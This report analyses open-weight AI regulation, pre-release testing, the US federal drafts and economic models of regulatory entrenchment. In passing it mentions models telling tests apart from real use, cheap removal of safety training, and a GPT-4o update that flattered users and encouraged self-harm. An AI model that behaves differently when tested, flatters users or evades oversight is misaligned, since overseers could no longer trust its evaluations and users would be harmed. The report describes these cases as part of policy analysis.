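# Open AI development, government information-gathering, and whether early regulation favours large firms

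## The dispute and its basic concepts

Open AI development means publishing AI models so that people outside the organisation that trained them can run, study and change them. Developers and governments disagree about how much the law should restrict it, as much over timing as over danger. A regulator who knows little about what a new kind of model can do can write rules at once or wait for better evidence while copies of the model spread. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

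Early mistakes may also be hard to undo. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, uses the history of the internet to argue that early choices about design and governance create path dependence, meaning that they limit what later policymakers can do (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It recommends, among other things, policies that generate evidence for later rules. In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued against restricting open development in this early period. Path dependence gives some support to both positions, because it is hard to abolish a licensing office or withdraw a published model.

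As of early December 2026, closed American models lead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and puts the best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that many American companies still build on Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The European Union has its AI Act, and several US states have passed AI laws, but the US federal government has not settled its own approach. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them and would let the federal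 government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### Three questions that people run together

The dispute is over whether governments should restrict the open release of models, whether they should require developers to hand over information, and who should bear the cost of either policy. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, though people often argue as if it did.

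In 2024 the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. In the same report, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises, the agency recommended building the capacity to monitor such models and to act as they improved. In August 2026 the Trump administration finished a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, before release. The scheme leaves out open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026), though Hess, in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026), describes the exemption as covering those that US companies make. The government therefore neither restricts American open models nor asks to review them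 before release.

The usual measure for the first question is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. It keeps regulators from blaming a new model for existing dangers. One weakness, as Bengio and colleagues point out, is that each release in a series may add an acceptably small risk while the total rises substantially.

Settling the first two questions does not settle the third. A restriction on open release burdens the developer and everyone who would have built on the model. A duty to report requires staff time and legal advice, and much of this is a fixed compliance cost, meaning that it does not shrink with the size of the firm. A $1 million audit would take 20 per cent of the yearly revenue of a firm earning $5 million, but 0.01 per cent for a firm earning $10 billion. Without a rule, whoever suffers from misuse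 bears the losses. Someone can therefore want the government to know much more about frontier models and still object to making a small laboratory pay for it. The government could instead pay for the testing itself or ask only the largest firms to do so.

### What "open" means

A model's weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Bengio and colleagues arrange the options for release on a scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next options are to let people use it only through an application such as a chatbot, and then to let other programs call it through an API, an interface that the developer controls. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further on the customer's own examples.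 In all these cases, the weights stay on the developer's machines.

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Many people call such models "open source", but that term also requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the model and, on stricter definitions, the release of its training data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training data and training code. Developers of fully open models publish the weights, data and code and set no limits on use.

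Licence terms matter less than this vocabulary suggests, because the download itself changes a regulator's position. Meta's licence forbade military use, but according to a report that Özcan and colleagues cite, people in China used its models for military purposes.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to illustrate how a developer loses control of a model by releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring the earlier version, because it controlled every copy in use. It gave up that option when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month. Sites that host models can delete their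 copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file can keep it and pass it on.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the maker also permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, cut off a user or strengthen the safeguards on copies already in circulation. The maker can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also strip out the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 model, for under $200 of computing. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost at a few thousand dollars for a much stronger Chinese model from September 2026.

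Users like open-weight models partly because the maker loses control of them. A business can run an open-weight model on its own machines, send no data to the maker and know that the maker cannot alter or retire the model. Customers of closed models have no such assurance. When OpenAI changed the access points for GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). Open weights also let outside researchers run safety studies that need access to the model's internals, and some of UK AISI's work depends on them.

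A government can learn of a fault in a closed model after release and still press the maker to repair it. Outsiders can examine an open model more thoroughly than a closed one after release, and without asking permission, but by then their findings can only help people defend themselves. Someone has to test an open model beforehand if the results are to affect its release. The American exemption for open models therefore fits poorly with the aim of early testing, whatever its merits for competition. Staged release partly solves this problem. The developer gives access to progressively larger groups and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up.

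### From voluntary access to prohibition

Governments have a range of measures to choose from. The table runs roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Measure | What it tells the government | What it demands of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | What the model can do, if the developer agrees to share it | Early access for officials, which the developer may refuse |
| Mandatory reporting | The facts a law lists, such as large training runs or serious incidents | Accurate reports by a deadline |
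| Published safety framework | How the developer plans to handle dangerous capabilities | A written plan, open to the public |
| Audit | Whether the developer's practice matches its plan and the law | Records and staff time for an outside examiner |
| Pre-release testing | Which dangerous capabilities testers can find before the public has the model | Time for the tests, and often a delay |
| Licensing | Whatever the application form requires | No building or release without official approval |
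| Prohibition | Very little, beyond any violations it detects | No building or release at all |

Real policies mix these. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). This is voluntary pre-release testing. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The public may not learn what officials find, or even how they test. In September, the White House had still not released the framework it had finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

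The difference between a published framework and an audit matters when a company departs from its own plan. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Meta had a framework, but according to Özcan and colleagues, it released its most advanced open-weight models that year with no public assessment against the framework. An outsider could not tell whether Meta had done the assessment privately or skipped it, but an auditor could have found out. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a clean result on a pre-release test is weaker evidence than it was a few years ago.

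Licensing is the largest step up in regulation because it gives an official the decision to release a model. Under milder rules, a developer may have to disclose, explain or wait, but it still makes that decision itself. In the United States, licensing also raises a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing regime should carry free-speech protections regardless. A ban on open weights would also face practical problems. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement one, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, finds that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

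More burdensome regulation does not necessarily give a government more information. Officials can learn a good deal from a modest reporting requirement, whereas a prohibition removes the models and users they would have learned from. A government that mainly wants to find out what models can do therefore has little reason to start with the most burdensome rules. One that already has good grounds to expect a particular release to cause a catastrophe might reasonably care less about what it would learn.

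### How to recognise entrenchment

Critics of early regulation often warn that it will entrench large firms. Entrenchment here means a lasting gain in the market position of an incumbent (an established, well-funded firm) because a rule makes it harder for others to enter or grow. This excludes gains that disappear within a year and gains the incumbent would have made without the rule.

Three signs are observable: fewer new developers release models each year; small projects close, leave the jurisdiction or sell to a larger company; and the biggest firms' share of usage or revenue rises. Economists often measure the last with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. If four firms each hold 25 per cent of the market, the index is 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one grows to 70 per cent and the others shrink to 10 per cent each, the index rises to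 5,200.

None of these signs shows what caused the change, so it has to be compared with what happened where the rule did not apply. In an invented example, the number of new developers falls from 20 a year to 12 in a country that adopts a rule, and from 20 to 15 in a similar country without it. If the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, the rule accounts for three of the eight missing entrants. Such a comparison is shaky for AI because developers sell the same model almost everywhere, and one large jurisdiction's rule can change what they do in places that never adopted it.

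The effect of regulation on competition also depends on which developers are counted. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025, but few organisations can afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model from scratch. A rule aimed at developers of leading models could stop new ones from entering without changing the number of people who adapt existing models. A clumsy rule could instead reduce the number of people adapting models without affecting entry among developers of leading ones.

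Strong economic forces push the AI market toward concentration even without regulation. Advanced chips and the researchers who know how to use them are expensive. According to Brookings, three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, and all three are competing to dominate AI. Large firms also hold data that others cannot get. Once a customer has built an application around one company's API, switching is costly and risky. Brookings also cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models account for about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, although open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance.

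Those figures date from January 2026 or earlier, and a month later Bengio and colleagues still described most risk management in the industry as voluntary. Binding AI rules can hardly have caused much of the concentration that already existed, so today's market shares are poor evidence that regulation entrenches large firms. They are still a reason to regulate carefully, because another fixed cost may matter more to an entrant already struggling to pay for chips.

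Restricting open release could entrench incumbents even if compliance cost nothing. Downloadable weights spare a small firm the expense of training, and without them it would have to rent a closed model from a company it may hope to compete with. But not all open developers are small. The leading American open-weight model comes from Amazon. The leading Chinese developers run heavy losses with support from state funds, and some new licences already oblige large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, as the House Homeland Security Committee reports. If a restriction moved customers from Amazon's open model to OpenAI's closed one, measured concentration might rise without any small project closing, so exits need to be counted alongside market shares.

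## Arguments over leaving open development free early on

Two documents from July 2023 contain most of the arguments still used about restricting open models before anyone knows much about their dangers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, government supervision of their developers and, in some cases, licensing. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with academics and think-tank researchers. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) replied that such rules could do more damage than the models. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, and his essay began as a red-team review of the proposal, a deliberate search for its weak points.

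### The 2023 exchange as premises

Anderljung and colleagues were concerned with general-purpose models that might, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon or evade human control. They reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Dangerous capabilities can appear in a model without warning, and testers may miss them.
2. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model that is in wide use.
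3. Capabilities spread quickly once a model exists, through open release, imitation or theft.
4. Voluntary self-regulation will probably not be enough.

They concluded that governments should help create safety standards, obtain regular information from developers and make sure developers comply. They would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder measures looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. They considered open release generally a public good, but suggested holding back potentially dangerous models until developers could show that release was safe.

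Anderljung and colleagues considered exempting models trained with fewer than about 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of the arithmetic involved. But someone could download an exempt model and train it past that level. They therefore raised the possibility of minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth as much computing. Those requirements could apply to open developers who were not trying to lead the field.

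Howard's case rests on different premises:

5. Nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself, any more than a computer or a pen, so a rule that demands safe models will confine the public to a restricted service.
6. People with the full model have far more power than people with the restricted service, and a licensing board would decide who gets to build one.
7. Controls on development will fail anyway, because people can steal weights and can pool their computers to train new models.
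8. Most people mean well, so wide access to the full model helps society to find and counter threats.
9. Society has time to learn before it acts, and it may never be able to undo bad rules.

He concluded that the law should regulate the use of models but not their training. People would be liable for harm they cause with a model. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need an audit first. Developers might also have to publish facts about how they built a model, much as food companies print nutrition labels. He wanted governments to hire more people who understand AI, keep their options open, and consult widely, including in affected communities.

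Howard argues that theft and expensive training runs would spread the technology only to rich organisations and criminals. Law-abiding people without much money would still be limited to the restricted service. This is his answer to an apparent inconsistency between premises 6 and 7, since a licensed company has no monopoly if everyone can steal its model.

### What has happened since

Testers still miss things. Anderljung and colleagues cited a string of letters that made GPT-3 malfunction, which a user discovered years after the model came out. They also worried that models might one day behave differently in tests, and models now increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This evidence supports their first premise but weakens their remedy, because standards and licences would depend on the same tests. It also slightly supports Howard's argument. Their paper quotes Dario Amodei, the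 head of Anthropic, as saying that some capabilities come to light only after a developer has deployed a model to a million people.

The claim about misuse has held up best for open weights, since users can cheaply remove the safeguards. The claim that capabilities spread quickly looks stronger than in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues wrote that others commonly matched or beat a new result within one or two years. In Raschka's ranking, the best downloadable model is now about three months behind the best closed one. But fast imitation makes a restriction in one country less useful, because a developer elsewhere may soon publish something similar.

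Self-regulation has been patchy, as Meta's 2025 releases without a published assessment showed, and California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws. This suggests that the public can't rely on voluntary promises for the information it needs, though it doesn't show that a licence is necessary.

Howard is right that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, but the proposal didn't require a guarantee. It would place no extra restrictions on a model that assessors judged very unlikely to pose severe risks. The comparison with a pen also leaves out that models differ in what they can do. A model that contains no useful information about pathogens is safer in that respect however its owner modifies it. Howard went further and argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But developers use their models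 before release, both for testing and for their own work. According to Roll Call, the House draft of June 2026 would make large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight.

His prediction that licensing concentrates power remains untested because the United States has not licensed frontier developers, though AI became concentrated without licensing. Anderljung and colleagues shared his worry, listing centralisation and regulatory capture among the dangers of their own proposal and suggesting subsidies to help smaller organisations comply.

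Howard was partly right that controls must fail. Users leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model within a week of its limited release in February 2023. He also expected that ordinary people could train powerful models together, perhaps on the graphics chips in gaming computers. Instead, the leading open models of 2026 came from Chinese companies backed by state funds. Training at the frontier still takes many specialised chips, so governments have more control over it than he expected.

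"We have time," Howard wrote, citing a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK. They put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent. It is too early to refute this forecast, although AI has advanced far faster since 2023 than such a low probability would suggest. The larger problem is that the forecast doesn't measure how soon AI could cause serious harm. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer defined transformative AGI as AI and robots that could do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. Helping someone attack a hospital's computers doesn't require cheap robots, so a serious attack could come very soon even if transformative AGI is decades away.

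In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought no deployed model yet appeared to pose the severe risks they had in mind. Three years later the administration was asking to examine frontier models before release, although Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the administration was sceptical of strict requirements for companies. Howard's related point, that waiting brings knowledge, has held up better. Governments and companies know much more about testing models than they did in 2023, though largely because they paid people to research it.

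### The 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The argument returned in July 2026, when reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A large group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories first argue on economic grounds that open weights let a small firm or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They say open weights also create competition among model makers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. Customers can keep their data and any improvements they make, and avoid depending on one supplier.

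On safety, the signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of similar strength to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that closed models may also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that if a country relies on only a few, a failure in one could cause widespread harm. The signatories therefore want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and no premature restrictions.

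Waiting for demonstrated harm makes more sense for a closed model, which the developer can withdraw, than for open weights. The letter's comparison with open-source software has a similar weakness. A business running a flawed web server wants to install the repair because the flaw endangers the business, but a criminal running a dangerous model has no reason to install a safer version.

Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models, replied on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It added that such a ban would not stop an authoritarian government from training a military model in secret. Anthropic instead wants tighter limits on selling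 chips to China, action against large-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

In its reply, Anthropic accepts much of the letter's economic argument but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when all goes well. Anthropic thinks rigorous testing before release should settle such questions.

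Testing can settle only part of this. A laboratory can measure how much a model helps someone plan an attack, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on things it cannot measure, such as how quickly hospitals will get a vaccine and how many firms will repair their software. Anthropic leaves open what should happen after a model fails a test. If an official could then forbid its release, mandatory testing would work much like a licence for the most capable models, and Howard's worry about who controls the licensing board would apply again. If failing had no consequences, the public would at least have a warning. The reply adds that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's cooperation, which would be hard to achieve.

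### Two mistakes that are hard to undo

Each side fears a mistake it may be unable to correct. A developer cannot recall weights that turn out to be dangerous. A government can repeal a mistaken rule, but firms that have already paid to comply may want to keep it because it holds back their rivals. Howard borrows a comparison with leaded petrol, which stayed on sale for decades because it was so profitable, even though engineers could have solved the same problem less harmfully.

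The errors are not equally permanent. Legislators can give a law an expiry date, but copies of a model can circulate for as long as anyone keeps them. The danger from an old model may shrink, though, as defenders repair the flaws it could exploit.

An invented example shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose that openly releasing a model is worth 10 units to society in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that the model is harmful and its release causes a loss of L. Releasing it now yields 20 − 0.1L on average.

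Alternatively, the government can restrict the model for one period, learn whether it is harmful, and allow release only if it proves safe. That gives 10 units in the second period with probability 0.9, or 9 on average. If there is a chance q that the government never lifts the rule, the average falls to 9(1 − q). Anderljung and colleagues suggested a comparable delay, in which developers would monitor a doubtful model for perhaps 12 months before treating it as safe.

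The two policies are equally good when 20 − 0.1L = 9(1 − q), which gives L = 110 + 90q. If the government always lifts the rule on time, the break-even L is 110. The delay then loses 10 units in the first period and an average of 1 in the second, because one model in ten never comes out. This total of 11 equals the expected loss from a one-in-ten chance of losing 110. If there is an even chance that the rule becomes permanent, the break-even L rises to 155.

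So distrust of government should change the decision only when L is within a certain range. For someone who sets q at 0 and someone who sets it at 0.5, that range is 110 to 155. Both would release the model if L were 80, and both would restrict it if L were 300. Much of the actual disagreement is about how large and how probable the harm is.

The example leaves out a great deal, some of which matters more than q. In the table, one assumption changes at a time, and the government is always assumed to lift the rule.

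| Change to the example | Break-even L |
|---|---|
| No change | 110 |
| Closed access still provides 6 of the 10 units per period, without the harm | 44 |
| Researchers gain 5 extra units from studying the released model | 160 |
| The waiting period exposes only half of harmful models | 210 |
| Three-quarters of the harm would happen anyway, through similar models from elsewhere | 440 |

The last row puts the marginal-risk argument in numbers and shows why the speed of imitation matters so much. If a foreign laboratory will publish an equally dangerous model next month, a domestic restriction gives up most of the benefit while preventing little of the harm. The second row strengthens the case for restriction, because restricting open weights gives up less of the benefit if people can still use the model through an API.

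L has to include losses to people who had no say in the release. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the damage, and weighed the benefits as society does, would release the model if L was below 1,100. If L was between 110 and 1,100, the developer would release the model even though society would prefer to hold it back for a period.

### Adopting a technology while its dangers are unknown

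In the example, the truth comes out all at once, but in the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), evidence arrives gradually. The model economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. The damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

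Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's numerical illustration, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability that one is still to come falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40.

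A planner who cares about the whole economy should switch a sector to the new technology when

N − O > m × [O/(r − g) + (d − 1)N/(r − h)].

Here O and N are the sector's current output under the old and new technology, which grow at rates g and h, and r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The damage from a disaster is d times the new technology's output. The remaining term, m, is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and the sector cannot switch back. The left side is therefore this year's gain from switching. The right side is the yearly chance of getting stuck, multiplied by the value of everything the sector would then lose: the output of the old technology and any damage beyond what the new one produces. (This is the version with the new technology equally suited to every sector, as in the illustration.)

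Acemoglu and Lensman set r at 4 per cent and g at 2 per cent, let damage range from one to five times output, and assume that half the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, their formula implies that about 3 per cent of sectors should switch within 20 years and nearly 80 per cent within 40. If it grows at 3.8 per cent, only about 30 per cent should have switched by year 40, and full adoption takes almost 60 years.

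The argument for adopting a better technology more slowly is that faster growth also makes a future disaster worse. Raising h from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent shrinks r − h from 1.4 to 0.2 percentage points, which multiplies the discounted cost of the damage by seven. A short delay, meanwhile, gives up little of the benefit, because most of it lies in the distant future. The result depends on large damages. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

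Unregulated firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, if the sectors where it is most dangerous to society are not those where firms themselves would lose most. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, the government can let low-risk sectors adopt freely and bar high-risk ones from adopting until later, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

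The sandbox regulates use, as Howard wanted, though with more caution than he showed. It suits hospitals and banks, which a regulator can inspect, but it does not restrain a criminal with downloaded weights. Acemoglu and Lensman's model therefore supports gradual adoption in sensitive sectors more clearly than it supports withholding weights. They advise caution in reading their results because the numbers that determine the right pace of adoption are so uncertain.

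They also assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, and their conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that if regulators learn about harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better because problems come to light sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger still if society can reverse it. Both conditions hold fairly well for a closed model. With open weights, wide use still reveals problems, but nobody can withdraw the copies. Staged release is an attempt to do some of the learning before the irreversible step of releasing the weights.

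### A learning period or a duty to produce evidence

In American politics, people who argue for waiting have mostly proposed stopping the states from regulating. In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for a "learning period" in which Congress would hold off new AI rules and prevent a patchwork of state laws. Congress did something similar for commercial spaceflight in 2004, when it temporarily barred most federal rules on the safety of people aboard, and it has repeatedly extended that pause. A temporary absence of rules can therefore become entrenched too, and this possibility is the counterpart to q in the worked example.

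The broadest attempt to leave development free failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In March 2026 the White House argued on constitutional lines that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

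The House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, is narrower. Its three-year override covers only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models and leaves states free to regulate how people use them. Howard draws a similar line between development and use, but the draft would also add federal duties on development. Roll Call reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors to check their compliance twice a year. Developers would report critical incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours. The federal testing body CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years.

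A pause of this sort could produce much information, whereas the 2025 moratorium offered only a pause on state laws. But the draft would also displace some existing sources of information, since it would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the present minimum into a federal maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. The Institute for Law & AI thought that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The draft's preemption and CAISI's authority would both end after three years, so unless Congress acted again, the government could lose its main civilian testers just as the states regained their powers.

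By contrast, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a government which waits for evidence without requiring anyone to produce it may wait indefinitely. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and have little reason to look for facts that would justify restricting them. The paper notes that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s demanded more evidence to delay regulation. It proposes that AI policy should first aim to help people identify and study the risks, and lists 15 regulatory goals for doing so.

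*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) similarly argues that policy should draw on evidence and also generate it, through testing before release, more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring for harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers.

The history of tobacco shows that an industry can misuse calls for evidence, but not that those now asking for evidence about open models are doing so. Many of them have published their models for anyone to examine. The stronger point is that the proof a measure needs should depend on how much harm it would do if mistaken. A mistaken reporting duty wastes some staff time, while a mistaken ban may destroy projects, so a reporting duty can reasonably rest on much weaker evidence. Howard's support for disclosure is compatible with this, although he would have applied most of the duties to the use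 of models.

Suppose that, in the worked example, a law requires a quick test before release that costs 1 unit and catches half of harmful models. The average result is 18 − 0.05L. This is better than releasing the model untested whenever L exceeds 40. It is also better than holding every model back for a period whenever L is below 180, even if that period would reveal the truth with certainty and the government would always lift the rule. A quick test can therefore be the best policy over a wide range of L, even if it is fairly poor. However, the calculation counts the cost to society as a whole. A volunteer group that gives its weights away collects almost none of the 20 units of benefit, but would still have to pay for the test unless the law exempted it or the government paid.

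## Economic models of how rules favour large firms

Paying for a safety test is a much greater burden for a volunteer group than for a large company. Economists have described four ways such differences can give incumbents a lasting advantage. Compliance can cost the same whatever a firm's size, a rule can cost rivals more than it costs the incumbent, an industry can shape the rules for its own benefit, and a small firm can run out of money while it waits for a licence. Each of these mechanisms can fail, under different conditions. Two recent models deal with rules that reward or require openness.

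### A duty that costs every firm the same

Suppose complying with a law costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a firm with sales of $10 billion and 20 per cent for one with sales of $10 million, which may be more than the smaller firm's entire profit. Someone thinking of starting a firm will expect $2 million less profit each year and may decide not to start it. With fewer entrants, incumbents keep more customers and can eventually charge them more.

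The duty deters fewer projects than those percentages suggest, because it only keeps out those that would otherwise have made less than $2 million a year. A firm about to spend $300 million training a frontier model won't give up because the duty adds less than 1 per cent to its costs. So a duty of this size does little to protect the leading laboratories from a well-funded newcomer, but it could stop many people from adapting existing models if the law covers them. The duty doesn't favour large firms if the cost of complying grows in proportion to the firm, if the government pays, or if small firms are exempt.

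Exemptions have some theoretical support. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, showed that when compliance costs large firms less relative to their size, lighter rules for small firms can sometimes make some people better off and nobody worse off. But an exemption makes compliance costs jump at the threshold. In the table, the law exempts firms with revenue below $100 million, and every firm makes a profit of 10 per cent of its revenue before paying to comply with the duty.

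| Annual revenue | Profit before the duty | Cost of the duty | Profit after the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million | none | $1 million |
| $99 million | $9.9 million | none | $9.9 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| $119 million | $11.9 million | $2 million | $9.9 million |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $2 million | $998 million |

The threshold removes the burden from the $10 million firm. But a firm with revenue of $99 million now loses money by growing, unless it gets past $119 million. It might limit its growth, split in two or sell itself to a larger company. The Australian Treasury's *Regulation and small business* warns of this disincentive. The disincentive is weaker for a start-up that expects its revenue to jump from $50 million to $500 million, since the duty would then cost only 0.4 per cent of its revenue. Exemptions may also help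 explain why medium-sized American firms bear higher compliance costs than small or large ones, a pattern described in The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*.

Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, modelled firms that differ in efficiency and face both a fixed compliance cost and a cost per unit of output. The most efficient firms grow past the exemption threshold and comply, moderately efficient firms cluster at the threshold, and the rest stay below it. Kaplow found that clustering can be good for society, because a firm that harms outsiders does less damage when it produces less. He also found that it may be best to exempt no firms, however expensive compliance is, because an exemption brings in firms that would not otherwise produce, and the harm they do to outsiders can exceed what they contribute.

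The case for exempting small firms therefore depends on how harm varies with firm size. In a 2004 model that favoured exemptions, Bradford assumed that the benefits of regulating a firm are generally proportional to its size. That is reasonable for a restaurant or a small factory, but much less so for a developer of open weights, because a group with no revenue can publish a model that millions of people download. A revenue threshold exempts such a group even when its model is as capable as a large company's.

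### A rule that costs rivals more

A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) considered a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. If the competitors' costs rise, they sell less or charge more, so the dominant firm can raise its price or take some of their customers. It gains if the price it can charge for its present output rises by more than its average cost. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

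The tactic has advantages over predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out. The dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first, and it profits even if every rival survives. In a later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987), Salop and Scheffman added that the firm may not need market power in the usual sense.

Their condition can be written as a formula. If a rule raises the rivals' cost of supplying one more unit by R, the price the dominant firm can charge rises by

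R ÷ [1 + e/((1 − s)f)].

Here s is the dominant firm's market share, e is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 per cent, and f is the percentage by which the rivals' supply then grows. Suppose a company has half the market for model access, which sells for $10 per million words processed. A monitoring rule adds $1 per million words to its rivals' costs and 10 cents to its own. If e is 1 and f is 2, the price rises by 50 cents, so the company gains 40 cents on every million words.

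If customers are so sensitive to price that e is 9, the price rises by only 10 cents and the company gains nothing, and if e is above 9, the company loses. Free downloadable models probably make customers more sensitive to price, since people can stop paying for access and run a model themselves. Open weights therefore offer some protection against this tactic, as long as the rule leaves them available.

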